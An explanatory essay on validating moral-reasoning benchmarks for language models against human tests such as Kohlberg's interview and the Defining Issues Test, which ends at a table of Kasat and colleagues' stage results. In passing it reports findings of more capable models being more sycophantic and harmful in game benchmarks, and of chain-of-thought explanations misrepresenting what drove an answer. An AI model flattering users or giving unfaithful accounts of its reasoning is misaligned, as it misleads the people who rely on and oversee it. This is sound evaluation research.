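# What Moral Reasoning Tests for Humans Teach About Moral Benchmarks for Language Models

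## How moral reasoning is tested in people and in language models

Tests of moral reasoning are designed to measure how people work out what is right rather than what they conclude. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg built the first widely used one for his 1958 doctoral dissertation, and psychologists have since refined it, replaced it and argued about what it measured. In recent years, computer scientists have put moral questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it. Some researchers wrote new questions for the models, while others used the psychologists' tests with little or no change.

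A moral test built for people is called an instrument, and it may be an interview, a questionnaire or a set of dilemmas. Models are usually tested with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models. The test-taker for either kind may be a person or a program.

### Kohlberg's stages and the interview

Kohlberg began with 72 boys aged 10, 13 and 16 from middle- and lower-class Chicago families. He told them stories in which two claims conflict and asked what the person in the story should do (Crain, 1985, *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*). In the best-known story, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist in her town has discovered a drug that might save her. The druggist pays $200 for the ingredients and charges $2,000 for a small dose. The woman's husband, Heinz, can raise about half of that. The druggist won't lower the price or let him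 pay the rest later, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked the boys whether Heinz should have done that.

Kohlberg was interested in the reasons a boy gave and cared little whether he answered yes or no. The interviewer kept probing for those reasons by asking whether Heinz had a right to the drug, whether he violated the druggist's rights, and what sentence a judge should give him. Kohlberg sorted the reasons into six stages, grouped into three levels.

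| Level | Stage | What makes an act right | One possible judgment of Heinz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1 | Obeying authority and escaping punishment | Wrong: you get punished for stealing |
| Preconventional | 2 | Serving one's own interests, with a fair exchange of favours | Right: his wife might do the same for him one day |
| Conventional | 3 | Being a good person in the eyes of family and community | Right: any decent husband would do it |
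| Conventional | 4 | Keeping the law and doing one's duty, so that society holds together | Wrong: if everyone with a good motive broke the law, there would be chaos |
| Postconventional | 5 | Protecting basic rights and fair procedures for changing laws | Right: life outranks property, though the judge should still impose a light sentence |
| Postconventional | 6 | Following principles of justice that every party could accept | Right: even the druggist would agree if he did not know whose place he would occupy |

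People at most stages can reach either verdict, and people at different stages can give the same reason for it. A child at Stage 1 and an adult at Stage 4 may both say that Heinz was wrong because stealing is against the law. When asked to explain further, the child can add only that thieves go to jail, while the adult has some idea of what laws do for a society. The phrase "right to life" is ambiguous in the same way. Crain notes that people at Stage 4 use it too, but they base the right on the authority of a religion or a social group. People at the postconventional level reason from principles that can justify existing rules or criticise them.

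Kohlberg held that everyone moves through the stages in the same order without skipping any, though many people stop partway. He stopped scoring Stage 6, the highest, partly because he and his colleagues found so few people who reasoned consistently at that stage, and partly because he had concluded that his dilemmas could not separate it from Stage 5.

The mature version of the method is the Moral Judgment Interview. *The Measurement of Moral Judgment* (Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues, 1987) provides its manual in three interchangeable forms. *Measuring Moral Judgment* (Elm and Weber, 1994) counts 17 steps in the scoring, in which a trained scorer breaks the transcript into separate judgments, matches each one with standard examples in the manual and then assigns a stage. Elm and Weber describe the interview as a production task, meaning that test-takers have to compose their own reasoning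 rather than choose from supplied answers.

### The Defining Issues Test

James Rest, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, took the opposite approach with his Defining Issues Test (DIT), first published in 1974. The DIT is a recognition task that supplies the reasons and has the test-taker judge how much each one matters. Kohlberg found this amusing and, according to *Alchemy and Beyond* (Rest, Thoma and colleagues, 1997), compared it to alchemy, because getting a measure of moral development from a multiple-choice form seemed to him like getting gold from lead.

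Rest had a theoretical reason for the change as well as a practical one. People can report what they concluded, but they are poor at reporting the mental operations behind it. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) points to an awkward pattern in published interviews, where Kohlberg's participants sounded like the philosopher John Rawls, whom Kohlberg admired, and the participants of his critic Carol Gilligan sounded like feminists. People may also understand an argument and give it weight without being able to produce it themselves.

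The original DIT has six dilemmas, including Heinz. Thoma (2023), one of Rest's long-time collaborators, traces all six to Kohlberg's work, though Elm and Weber attribute only three to Kohlberg. Each dilemma comes with 12 items, which Rest's group condensed from people's answers in Kohlberg's interviews. The test-taker first says what the character should do, with "can't decide" as an option, then rates every item on a five-point scale from "great" to "no" importance, and finally ranks the four most important.

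In one dilemma from the revised test, *DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999), Mustaq Singh's family is near starvation during a famine in northern India, and a rich man is hoarding food to sell later at a profit. The question is whether Mustaq should steal some. The 12 items include whether he is brave enough to risk getting caught, whether the community's laws ought to be upheld, what values will be the basis for social cooperation, and whether laws are blocking the "most basic claim" that anyone in a society can make. A few items sound impressive but are nonsense, included to catch people who choose by style. Each item is a question that gives only a fragment of an argument. Rest thought a fragment would mean more to someone who already has the line of thought in mind and can fill in the rest.

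The usual result is the P score, the weight a test-taker gives to postconventional considerations when ranking. It uses only the four ranked items. A postconventional item earns 4 points in first place, 3 in second, 2 in third and 1 in fourth; any other item earns nothing. Suppose someone puts the "most basic claim" item first, the community's laws second, the values behind cooperation third and Mustaq's courage fourth, and suppose that the scoring key lists only the first and third choices as postconventional. The ranking earns 4 + 2 = 6 points out of a possible 10. Multiplying by 10 puts it on a scale of 100:

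10 × (4 + 2) = 60

The scorer adds the points from all six dilemmas and converts the total, out of 60, to a percentage. The maximum is 95%, because some dilemmas have only three postconventional items to rank. Rest's group later proposed a replacement called the N2 index, which uses the ratings as well as the rankings.

Rest thought of development as a gradual shift in how much people rely on each kind of thinking, so his test gives people a numerical score, such as a P score of 60, rather than assigning them to a stage as Kohlberg's does. Elm and Weber warn against comparing results from the two tests. Recognising an argument is easier than producing one, so people who score at Stage 4 in an interview may well give a good deal of weight to postconventional items on the DIT.

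### Two instruments from outside Kohlberg's tradition

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) comes from the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham, who argue that human morality grows out of several distinct intuitions: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The standard version, which Graham, Haidt and colleagues published in 2011, has 30 scored items, six for each foundation. For half of the items, test-takers rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong, for example "whether or not someone suffered emotionally". For the other half, they rate their agreement with statements such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn." The result is a profile of five averages, with no overall score or level of morality. The questionnaire records what people say they care about, but not their reasoning.

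In sacrificial dilemmas, people judge whether it is acceptable to harm one person to save several. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the most famous one in 1967, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and the driver can steer it onto a side track where it will kill one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later added a version in which the trolley can be stopped only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the man, although both acts kill one person to save five. Since the early 2000s, psychologists have used batteries of such cases. They commonly label a choice to sacrifice the one person as utilitarian, after the theory that the best act produces the most good, and a refusal as deontological, after theories built on duties and rights. They then score responses by counting these choices.

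### Four kinds of benchmark for language models

The simplest moral benchmark works like a school exam with an answer key. ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, contains more than 130,000 short examples that people labelled. In an invented example of this type, a narrator says he parked across the hospital's ambulance bay because it was closer to the café, and the model has to say whether he clearly did something wrong. The model's score is the share of its answers that match the labels. This makes marking easy, but it restricts the test to cases on which the labellers agree.

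MoralChoice, by Nino Scherrer and colleagues (2023), is closer to an opinion survey. According to an overview of the field in MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, it has 1,367 scenarios, each offering two actions. In about half of them the decent choice is obvious, as in "Should I stop for a pedestrian on the road?" The rest, such as "Should I tell a white lie?", have no correct answer, so the researchers record which action a model prefers and how strongly. Most of the models they surveyed chose the commonsense action in the clear cases and wavered in the open ones.

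A third approach gives a model a test designed for people. For example, a researcher might use an MFQ item to ask the model to rate, from 0 to 5, how relevant emotional suffering is to its judgments of right and wrong. Researchers have done this with the DIT, the MFQ and trolley-style dilemmas about self-driving cars. They can then compare the model's answers with existing human results, often from thousands of people, but the comparison may not be valid.

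Since 2025, some benchmarks have let the model write freely and then marked its answer against a rubric, a checklist of things a good answer should contain. In another invented example, the model is asked what a nurse should do after discovering a colleague's medication error. An answer might gain credit for noticing that the patient could still be in danger and lose credit for advising the nurse to keep quiet. MoReBench, which MINT Research considers the most methodologically ambitious of the benchmarks it covers, has 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria written by experts, or about 23 per scenario. A model can score well on it with different conclusions, provided it addresses the considerations in the rubric.

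### What a score is evidence of

People draw claims of different strengths from such scores. The weakest is that one model did better than another on these questions. A stronger claim places the model on a human scale, perhaps at the level of a college student. The strongest is that the model reasons well about morality and that people can therefore rely on it in situations the test never covered. This last claim conflates moral performance, which is giving morally acceptable answers, with moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. Researchers cannot distinguish the two by checking answers against a key alone.

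Psychologists call the attribute that a test aims to measure its construct, which here is moral reasoning. Nobody can observe a construct directly, as one can observe height, so the evidence that a test measures it has to be indirect. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. This includes convergent evidence, that scores rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same construct, and discriminant evidence, that they do not follow measures of something else too closely.

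Rest's group set out in advance what evidence the DIT would need. Scores should be higher in groups with more education and more expertise in moral questions, rise as individuals grow older, and go up after courses in ethics. They should also correlate with understanding moral arguments, with helpful behaviour and with views on civil liberties. No single result would settle the matter, so *DIT2* bases its case on the combination and on the lack of any rival construct that explains all the results equally well.

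Reliability is the degree to which scores stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. If a person takes the test twice in a month, the results should be close. If two scorers read the same interview, they should assign the same stage. The items within a test should also agree with one another, which researchers usually measure with Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient that approaches 1 as agreement increases. For the original DIT, Rest and colleagues report an alpha in the high .70s to low .80s, and about the same figure for people who take it twice. A reliable test can still measure something other than what it was designed to measure.

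*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review presented at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, examined 445 language-model benchmarks to find out how often their makers attend to these issues. The review started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened out clearly irrelevant ones, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each article, a reviewer answered questions about the benchmark's purpose, tasks and scoring, and about what its authors claimed.

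Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were of concepts with no agreed meaning. Benchmarks for alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend, often had this problem; the reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example. Some articles (12.3%) took all their test items from readily available datasets, and another 27.0% took some of them from such datasets. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most of the articles a reader cannot tell a real difference between two models from noise. Some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure appeared in 53.4% of the articles.

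That last figure is, if anything, too high, because the reviewers accepted an argument that the tasks resembled real work, which is much less than Rest required of the DIT. Their coding was also not very precise. Two reviewers read each of 46 articles, and their agreement was moderate (a kappa of .524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, and moral benchmarks were only a small part of what it covered. Its finding describes habits in the field, so the validity of any particular moral benchmark has to be judged case by case.

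### The DIT meets language models

The DIT reached language models in 2023, when Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues at Microsoft gave it to seven of them (*Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*). They used five of the six original dilemmas, dropping one about a doctor asked to give a suffering patient an overdose of painkiller because most of the models would not answer it. They added four stories of their own, to widen the range of cultures and to make sure that some stories were not in any model's training data. In one, Rajesh, a schoolteacher who eats meat, can rent a room in a strictly vegetarian neighbourhood only if he keeps his diet secret. One of the 12 items for this story is whether society has a right to dictate what an individual eats.

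Each model saw every dilemma in 48 versions, with the items and possible answers in different orders, in case it favoured whatever came first. The team also calculated the average score for a random ranking, which is 25 points when three of the 12 items are postconventional, 33.3 when four are, and 30.56 across all nine dilemmas.

GPT-3, the oldest model, scored 29.84. It could not follow the full instructions, and even with a simplified prompt it tended to choose the items in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 regardless of their content. GPT-4 scored 55.68. In surveys of people, high-school students average between 20 and 30, college students and general adults 40 to 46, and graduate students 53 to 63. Tanmay and colleagues therefore placed GPT-4 among the graduate students. They placed the other five models (two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-3.5, PaLM-2 and Llama2-Chat) at roughly the level of ordinary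 adults or college students.

The averages hide a lot of variation across dilemmas. No model beat chance on two of the nine, and GPT-4 did exceptionally well on a story about a school newspaper but worse than most of the other models on the one about Rajesh. Leaving out a single story was enough to move a model up a level of education. PaLM-2 gave no answer to the story about an escaped prisoner, so the team recalculated every model's average without it, and on the remaining eight dilemmas the December 2022 version of ChatGPT scored 56.44, which is inside the graduate range. The human and model scores are also not fully comparable, because the human averages come from people who took Rest's dilemmas, while four of the nine stories the models answered were new, with items that the researchers had assigned to stages themselves.

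Tanmay and colleagues caution against taking the scores at face value, given known criticisms of the DIT. They nonetheless end by asking whether everyday moral decisions should be left to such models, and whether a future model that outscored lawyers and judges should replace them. All seven models are long out of date. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) had 13 later models answer six dilemmas in their own words and used other language models to assign each answer a stage on Kohlberg's scale. The grading models classed 86% of the answers as Stage 5 or 6, the top of the scale, against roughly 20% for human adults.

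## Separating moral reasoning from verbal ability and general capability

GPT-4's score in the graduate-student range is weak evidence of moral reasoning if the DIT mainly tests reading. Rest and colleagues require test-takers to read at least at the level of a 12-year-old, and many of the items are abstract fragments. They say that a person who can't make sense of an item gives it a low rating and passes over it. A person who understands the item but finds it unconvincing does the same, so the scorer can't tell the two apart. Poor readers may therefore get low P scores whatever they think about justice.

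Psychologists call an unwanted influence of this kind a confound. Verbal ability is a troublesome one because people with large vocabularies tend to do well on all sorts of written tests and to stay in education longer. In samples that run from junior high school students to PhDs, level of education accounts for 30 to 50% of the variance in DIT scores. Rest's group count this in the test's favour, but a vocabulary test would probably show a similar pattern. They also report a correlation in the .60s between DIT scores and how well people understand moral arguments. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) Verbal ability may contribute to this result too, since understanding an argument is partly a verbal skill.

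### The gifted adolescents

*Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal Ability?* (Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow, 1995) tested the suspicion that the DIT measures verbal ability, using adolescents in the top 0.5% of intellectual ability. In two independent studies, these adolescents scored higher on the DIT than people their age with average ability. They also outscored college freshmen four to five years older.

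The second comparison is a problem for a test of development because the freshmen had more years of schooling and more experience with rules and institutions, which on Rest's theory should have put them ahead. Sanders and colleagues considered verbal ability, other major markers of general intelligence and several other psychological variables as possible explanations for the younger group's lead, and traced it to verbal ability. They concluded that their data did not confirm the hypothesis that the DIT is distinct from ordinary measures of verbal ability, and they advised anyone who studies moral reasoning to measure verbal ability too. They thought the same advice applied to tests of creativity, ego development and self-actualisation.

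"Did not confirm" is weaker than "refuted", and it suits the design because a comparison between groups that differ in verbal ability cannot separate two explanations for the lead. One is that the DIT gives credit for vocabulary, which would contaminate the P score. The other is that verbally gifted children read more, follow arguments sooner and so work out earlier than others how a society might organise itself fairly. In that case, verbal ability would be a cause of good moral reasoning, and the high P scores would be correct.

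### What a moral score adds

Sanders and colleagues framed their question as one of incremental validity, meaning what a score predicts beyond what simpler measures already predict. One way to find out is to calculate a partial correlation. This estimates how closely two things would go together among people who all had the same level of a third. Let *a* be the correlation between the moral test and some outcome, *b* the correlation between the moral test and verbal ability, and *c* the correlation between the outcome and verbal ability. The partial correlation between test and outcome, with verbal ability held constant, is

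(*a* − *b* × *c*) / √[(1 − *b*²) × (1 − *c*²)]

The product *b* × *c* in the numerator is the correlation that the test and the outcome would have if verbal ability were their only connection. The denominator rescales what remains after this product is subtracted.

Suppose that a medical school gives its students a moral reasoning test and a vocabulary test, and supervisors later rate how well each student handles ethical problems on the ward. The moral test correlates .40 with the ratings, which looks respectable. It also correlates .50 with vocabulary, however, and vocabulary correlates .60 with the ratings. Verbal ability alone would produce a correlation of .50 × .60 = .30, so:

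(.40 − .30) / √(.75 × .64) = .10 / .69 ≈ .14

Vocabulary alone accounts for 36% of the variance in the ratings, and adding the moral test raises that to about 37.3%, so the school would learn almost as much from the vocabulary test by itself.

Even .14 may be too high. No vocabulary test measures verbal ability perfectly, and the verbal ability it misses still affects the moral score, where it can be mistaken for moral reasoning. Researchers who control for a confound with a poor measure of it therefore tend to find incremental validity that isn't there. If the vocabulary test in this example had a reliability of .80, correcting for its measurement error would reduce the partial correlation from .14 to about .04.

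The formula can also remove too much. If verbal ability helps people reason about morality, removing everything that correlates with verbal ability also removes some of the moral reasoning. The result shows whether the moral test adds information, which is what the school's admissions office needs to know, but it doesn't show whether moral reasoning is a separate faculty.

### The reply from Rest's group

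Thoma, Narvaez, Rest and Derryberry replied in 1999 with what Rest and colleagues describe as a review of more than 20 studies. Rest and colleagues report that DIT scores predict the seven kinds of evidence they had asked for in advance "above and beyond" what verbal ability and general intelligence predict. The review also addressed political outlook, a rival explanation with its own literature.

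A review of this kind is better than a study of prodigies in one respect, because it can include people with a more ordinary spread of ability. But "above and beyond" can describe a large contribution or one as small as the 1.3 percentage points in the medical school, so the size of the contribution matters more than its existence. The most informative item on the group's list may be a review of more than 50 studies of moral education, which does not depend on partial correlations. Students who discussed dilemmas gained .41 of a standard deviation on the DIT, against .09 in the comparison groups. Discussing dilemmas is unlikely to have improved their general vocabulary by that much, but it might have taught them what a good answer sounds like, which is a different confound.

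Pitt Derryberry, who co-wrote the reply, later collected new data. *Moral Judgment Developmental Differences between Gifted Youth and College Students* (Derryberry, Wilson and Snyder, 2005) compared 97 gifted adolescents with 140 college students on moral judgment, ACT scores (the ACT is an American college entrance exam), personality, and attributional complexity, which is roughly a taste for complicated explanations of behaviour. The gifted group again scored higher on moral judgment. However, the other measures that accounted for moral judgment differed between the two groups, so whatever explains the scores of gifted adolescents may not explain everyone's.

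Derryberry, Jones and colleagues (2007), in *Assessing the relationship among Defining Issues Test scores*, gave 117 people the DIT and an intelligence test that separates crystallised ability (acquired knowledge and vocabulary) from fluid ability (the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems). They fitted a structural equation model, which estimates the links between underlying abilities rather than between raw scores. Crystallised ability predicted DIT scores and overlapped with them a good deal. Fluid ability barely predicted DIT scores in the sample as a whole, though the link grew stronger for advanced moral judgment. The model supported treating the two tests as separate sources of information, which the researchers took as support for the DIT's construct validity.

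Sanders and colleagues could accept most of that. They had singled out verbal ability, which is largely crystallised, and the overlap was where they would have expected it. The 2007 result counts against the claim that the DIT is only a vocabulary test. It does not show that the rest of what the DIT measures is large enough to be useful, and a sample of 117 is too small to settle that. In a sample that size, a partial correlation has to reach about .18 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the medical school's .14 would not be statistically distinguishable from zero.

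### Why a narrow range of ability matters

Studying only gifted people also weakens any correlation with ability, because everyone in the sample has nearly the same ability. If ability follows a bell curve, its standard deviation within the top 0.5% is only about 0.29 times that of the whole population. A correlation of .50 between verbal ability and the DIT in the whole population would then shrink to about .17 in this group.

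*The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, gives an example from research on intelligence and reaction time. The average correlation between decision time and intelligence was −.22 across studies that relied heavily on students, but −.49 on a similar task in a representative sample of 55-year-olds. Because the tasks were not identical, the range of ability may not explain the whole difference.

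The narrow range of ability within the gifted group makes the DIT look more distinct from verbal ability than it is, which works against the conclusion that Sanders and colleagues reached. Their comparison with average adolescents has the opposite bias, because comparing people at the far end of a distribution with people in the middle exaggerates the role of whatever separates them. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) have since argued that a narrow range need not invalidate a study if the ability test is hard enough to spread people out. They divided more than 2,300 people in the top 1% of ability into quarters by their scores at age 13 on the SAT, a college entrance exam meant for much older students, and found that differences within this group mattered for later accomplishments. This supports using hard ability tests with gifted children, but it cannot show how the DIT and verbal ability relate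 across the rest of the population.

Verbal ability probably makes up a substantial part of a DIT score, but not all of it. Readers therefore can't judge how much of a DIT result reflects moral reasoning unless it is reported with a measure of verbal ability.

### Moral benchmarks and general capability

For language models, the counterpart of verbal ability is general capability, meaning how well a model does across ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. The 2023 DIT results suggested a connection between general capability and DIT scores. GPT-3 scored at chance level, and GPT-4, the most capable model tested, scored highest.

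Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely a range of benchmarks that developers cite as evidence of safety are connected to general capability. The title is their word for misrepresenting capability gains as safety progress. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard capability benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense puzzles. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 scores that varied most across the models. This combination captured 70.8% of the variance, so the models differed mainly in how well they did across all the benchmarks. Each model's value on this combination became its capability score.

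The researchers then correlated the models' ranks on capability with their ranks on each safety benchmark. They did the same with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, for the 21 models where they could estimate it. In the selection below, a higher benchmark score always means safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
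|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Matching people's labels for everyday moral cases | .82 | .82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | .81 | .83 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding American social stereotypes | .29 | .03 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −.50 | −.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating back the answer a user prefers | −.67 | −.67 |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, which are meant to measure much the same thing, correlate at .815. Their own data provide a closer comparison. The capability dimension captures 70.8% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks used to derive it, so a typical one of those benchmarks should correlate with it at about √.708, or .84. ETHICS correlates with it at .82, nearly as strongly. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on ETHICS, also co-wrote *Safetywashing*,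 so this is hardly a hostile assessment.

On MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, by contrast, more capable models behaved worse. Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS tests moral knowledge while the other two test propensities, meaning what a model tends to do. They class these negative correlations as low because they want to know whether benchmark scores improve automatically as models get bigger. But the sign doesn't matter for whether a benchmark measures anything besides capability. A correlation of −.67 means that capability predicts a good deal of the sycophancy score too.

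The researchers also warn against guessing from a benchmark's subject how much it depends on capability. Their results on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, support this warning. On the same set of exam questions, one standard measure of calibration correlated .96 with accuracy and another .20, so small choices in scoring can determine whether a benchmark is redundant.

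All of these figures describe models from 2024 and earlier. *MoReBench* (2025), the rubric-marked benchmark, found a very different pattern in 14 reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The models included versions of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Their moral scores had almost no relation to their results on Chatbot Arena (a ranking by users' votes), Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions), AIME 25 (competition mathematics) or LiveCodeBench (programming), with correlations from −.245 to .216. In the Claude 4, gpt-oss and Qwen3 families, the smallest model scored highest.

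This looks like the discriminant evidence that ETHICS lacked, but two problems weaken it. Smaller models wrote longer chains of thought, which gave them more chances to satisfy the rubric. When the team corrected for length, the finding about size largely disappeared, and the largest model led in four of the five families that contained models of different sizes. The correlations are also very imprecise. With 14 models, an observed correlation of .216 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.36 to .67, even if the models count as a random sample.

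Like the gifted adolescents, the models in *MoReBench* are a select group. Ren and colleagues included everything from a model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to some of the strongest open models of early 2024, while *MoReBench* compared only recent reasoning models. A correlation as high as the one for ETHICS could be much smaller in such a group. Unlike *MoReBench*, ETHICS also shares its answer-key format with most capability benchmarks, so models that are good at picking the keyed answer may do well on both for that reason alone.

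Noise in the moral scores would also produce a low correlation with capability. *MoReBench* graded the models' final answers separately from their chains of thought, which for closed models are usually summaries generated by the developer's software. The two sets of scores correlated .47 with the length correction and .21 without it. If a model's moral score depends that much on which part of its output is graded, it can hardly correlate strongly with mathematics. As Ren and colleagues say of their own method, a low correlation with capability does not prove that a benchmark is good.

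### Controlling for capability

The remedy that Sanders and colleagues recommended is easy to apply to models, because capability scores for most well-known models are already public and researchers don't have to run an extra test, as they would with human subjects. Ren and colleagues ask the makers of every new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability. For moral benchmarks, this would at least expose cases in which a developer could claim a moral advance after only training a bigger model.

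Incremental validity also requires an outcome to predict. In the medical school, the partial correlation used supervisors' ratings, but *Safetywashing* and *MoReBench* only correlate one set of test scores with another. To show that a moral benchmark adds something, researchers would need an independent record of how models behave, and would have to show that the benchmark and capability scores together predict it better than capability scores alone. This standard is hard to meet for a benchmark as close to capability as ETHICS. If capability correlated .60 with the outcome, ETHICS would have to correlate above .49 with the same outcome to add anything.

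The small number of models is a harder problem to fix. Detecting the medical school's partial correlation of .14 takes about 185 independent cases, and with 14 cases the correlation would have to exceed .55. Models are also not independent cases, since many share a developer, a design and much of their training data. The 14 models in *MoReBench* come from five companies. Within five of the six model families, scores for identifying the relevant moral considerations differ by about seven percentage points or less, while the full set spans 37 points. The effective sample size is therefore closer to six than to 14.

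Finally, two constructs can be highly correlated and still be distinct. Rest and colleagues make this point about political outlook, using the example of height and weight. In language models, training compute is one common cause of such correlations. More compute tends to improve both a model's mathematics and its moral labelling, and would do so even if the two relied on quite different processes inside the model. Comparing finished models cannot show whether those processes differ.

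Researchers would learn more by changing one ability while holding the other constant, as the studies of moral education did with people. They could train copies of a single model on moral problems and check whether the copies' moral scores rise while their scores in mathematics and general knowledge stay the same. If only the moral scores rose, that would be better evidence of a separate construct than any correlation across 14 or 26 models, provided the copies had learned more than how a good answer sounds.

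## Whether principled language shows principled reasoning

People can also learn how a good moral answer sounds and give one in an interview. Kohlberg was not very worried about this. In 1976 he called the scoring of interviews "relatively error-free" because he thought candid people would reveal how they reason if asked the right questions. Rest and colleagues disagreed. They saw an explanation as another piece of behaviour, and thought psychologists had to show that it was a record of someone's reasoning before treating it as one.

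### What people can report about their own reasoning

Rest and colleagues built their case on experiments in which people did not know the reasons for their own judgments. In 1980, Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc flashed drawings of irregular polygons too briefly for anyone to notice them. Participants later could not tell these polygons from new ones, yet they preferred the ones they had been shown and could not say why. Experts often cannot explain how they solve problems, and a three-year-old can speak grammatically without being able to state any rule of grammar. If moral judgment works like this, people may judge by principles they cannot put into words, or state principles that played no part in the judgment.

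Interviewees may also tell psychologists what the psychologists expect to hear. Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like Rawls, Gilligan's sounded like feminists, and Youniss and Yates reported interviewees who said they did not deliberate about their moral actions at all. Rest and colleagues suspected that people who have to explain themselves repeat what they think is current psychological theory. If psychologists then quote the explanations that fit their own theory as evidence for it, their argument is circular.

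This criticism has limits. People have no reasons to report for liking a polygon, but they often do work through a moral argument in words. The three sets of interviews also differed in their questions and participants. Kohlberg's original participants were all boys, for example, while Gilligan is known for interviewing women. Even so, a scorer who hears a principled reason needs further evidence before concluding that it produced the judgment.

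Turpin and colleagues (2023), cited by Kasat and colleagues, found that a language model's step-by-step explanation can also misrepresent what determined its answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

### Writing reasons and recognising them

Rest's alternative was to supply the reasons and ask people to judge them. He and his colleagues thought moral arguments were easier to recognize than to produce, just as most people would struggle to recall their telephone number from ten years ago but could pick it out of a list of five. They blamed Kohlberg's interview for his awkward finding that postconventional reasoning rarely appeared in any country.

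Narvaez and Gleason (2007), in *The Relation of Moral Judgment Development and Educational Experience to Recall*, describe interviews and recognition tasks as opposite extremes. An interview measures only what people can express unaided and requires skill in persuasion, so almost only highly educated, articulate people score high. A recognition task gives as much help as possible, so it picks up half-formed understanding. It cannot show whether test-takers could or would think of the argument without seeing it written down.

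Narvaez and Gleason tried a method in between. They had 37 undergraduates, 34 Lutheran seminarians and 16 graduate students in philosophy or political science read and then recall texts containing fragments of moral arguments from different stages. In one story, an insurance company overpays a poor mother of three and would never find out if she kept the money. The undergraduates were best at recalling the lower-stage arguments and the graduate students the higher-stage ones. People with higher DIT scores recalled more of the most advanced arguments, even after the researchers controlled for age and educational experience. Verbal ability may still explain part of this, since age and education aren't good substitutes for measuring it.

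Recall works as a test for people because they forget an argument's wording and have to rebuild it from what they understand. A language model that still has the text in its input can copy it word for word, so the test is of little use for models.

When models take recognition tasks, their choices may also depend on how the options are presented. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's choices. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

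### Nonsense among the reasons

A person who can't compose an impressive argument may still pick one from a list because it sounds impressive. The DIT includes nonsense items to detect this. Rest's group, who call them M-items, wrote five, using complicated syntax or lofty vocabulary. The famine story in DIT2 includes a question that looks like an M-item, though Rest and colleagues do not label it as one: "Is the epitome of eating reconcilable with the culpability of stealing?"

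The scorer gives ranked M-items the same 4, 3, 2 or 1 points that postconventional items get in the P score, and adds them up across all the stories. In the original procedure, a total of 8 or more invalidated the person's whole protocol, meaning all their answers. The procedure introduced with DIT2 discards a protocol only when the total is more than 10. Someone who ranks M-items first in two stories has 4 + 4 = 8 points, which fails the old check but passes the new one. If that person also ranks an M-item second in a third story, the total is 11 and the protocol fails both. Rest and colleagues discard the whole protocol because they know of no way to correct it.

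If the five M-items are in five different stories of 12 items each, someone who ranks at random will average about 4.2 points, well below these cutoffs. That person has about a one-in-seven chance of reaching 8 and a one-in-33 chance of exceeding 10. The check catches people who prefer lofty but meaningless items, but it misses most people who answer at random. Rest's group looks for random answers separately, by comparing each person's ratings with their rankings. Over 25 years, they discarded most of their rejected protocols because of that comparison.

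M-items catch only people who fail to notice that a statement is meaningless. A student may have learned in an ethics course that examiners like phrases such as "the basis for social cooperation". She will then rank the real postconventional items high, rank the nonsense low and pass the check, whether or not she uses postconventional reasoning herself. Language models are trained on far more writing about ethics than she has read, so they could easily do the same.

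### Thirteen models at the top of the scale

Kasat and colleagues think that this is roughly what models do. Their 13 models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and several from the Llama and Qwen families, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The six dilemmas were the Heinz story, the trolley problem, and stories about a lifeboat, a doctor who must decide whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. The researchers asked for an answer directly, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or told the model to respond as a moral philosopher. They collected more than 600 answers, which fell into these stages:

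| Stage | Share of model answers | Share Kasat and colleagues give for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

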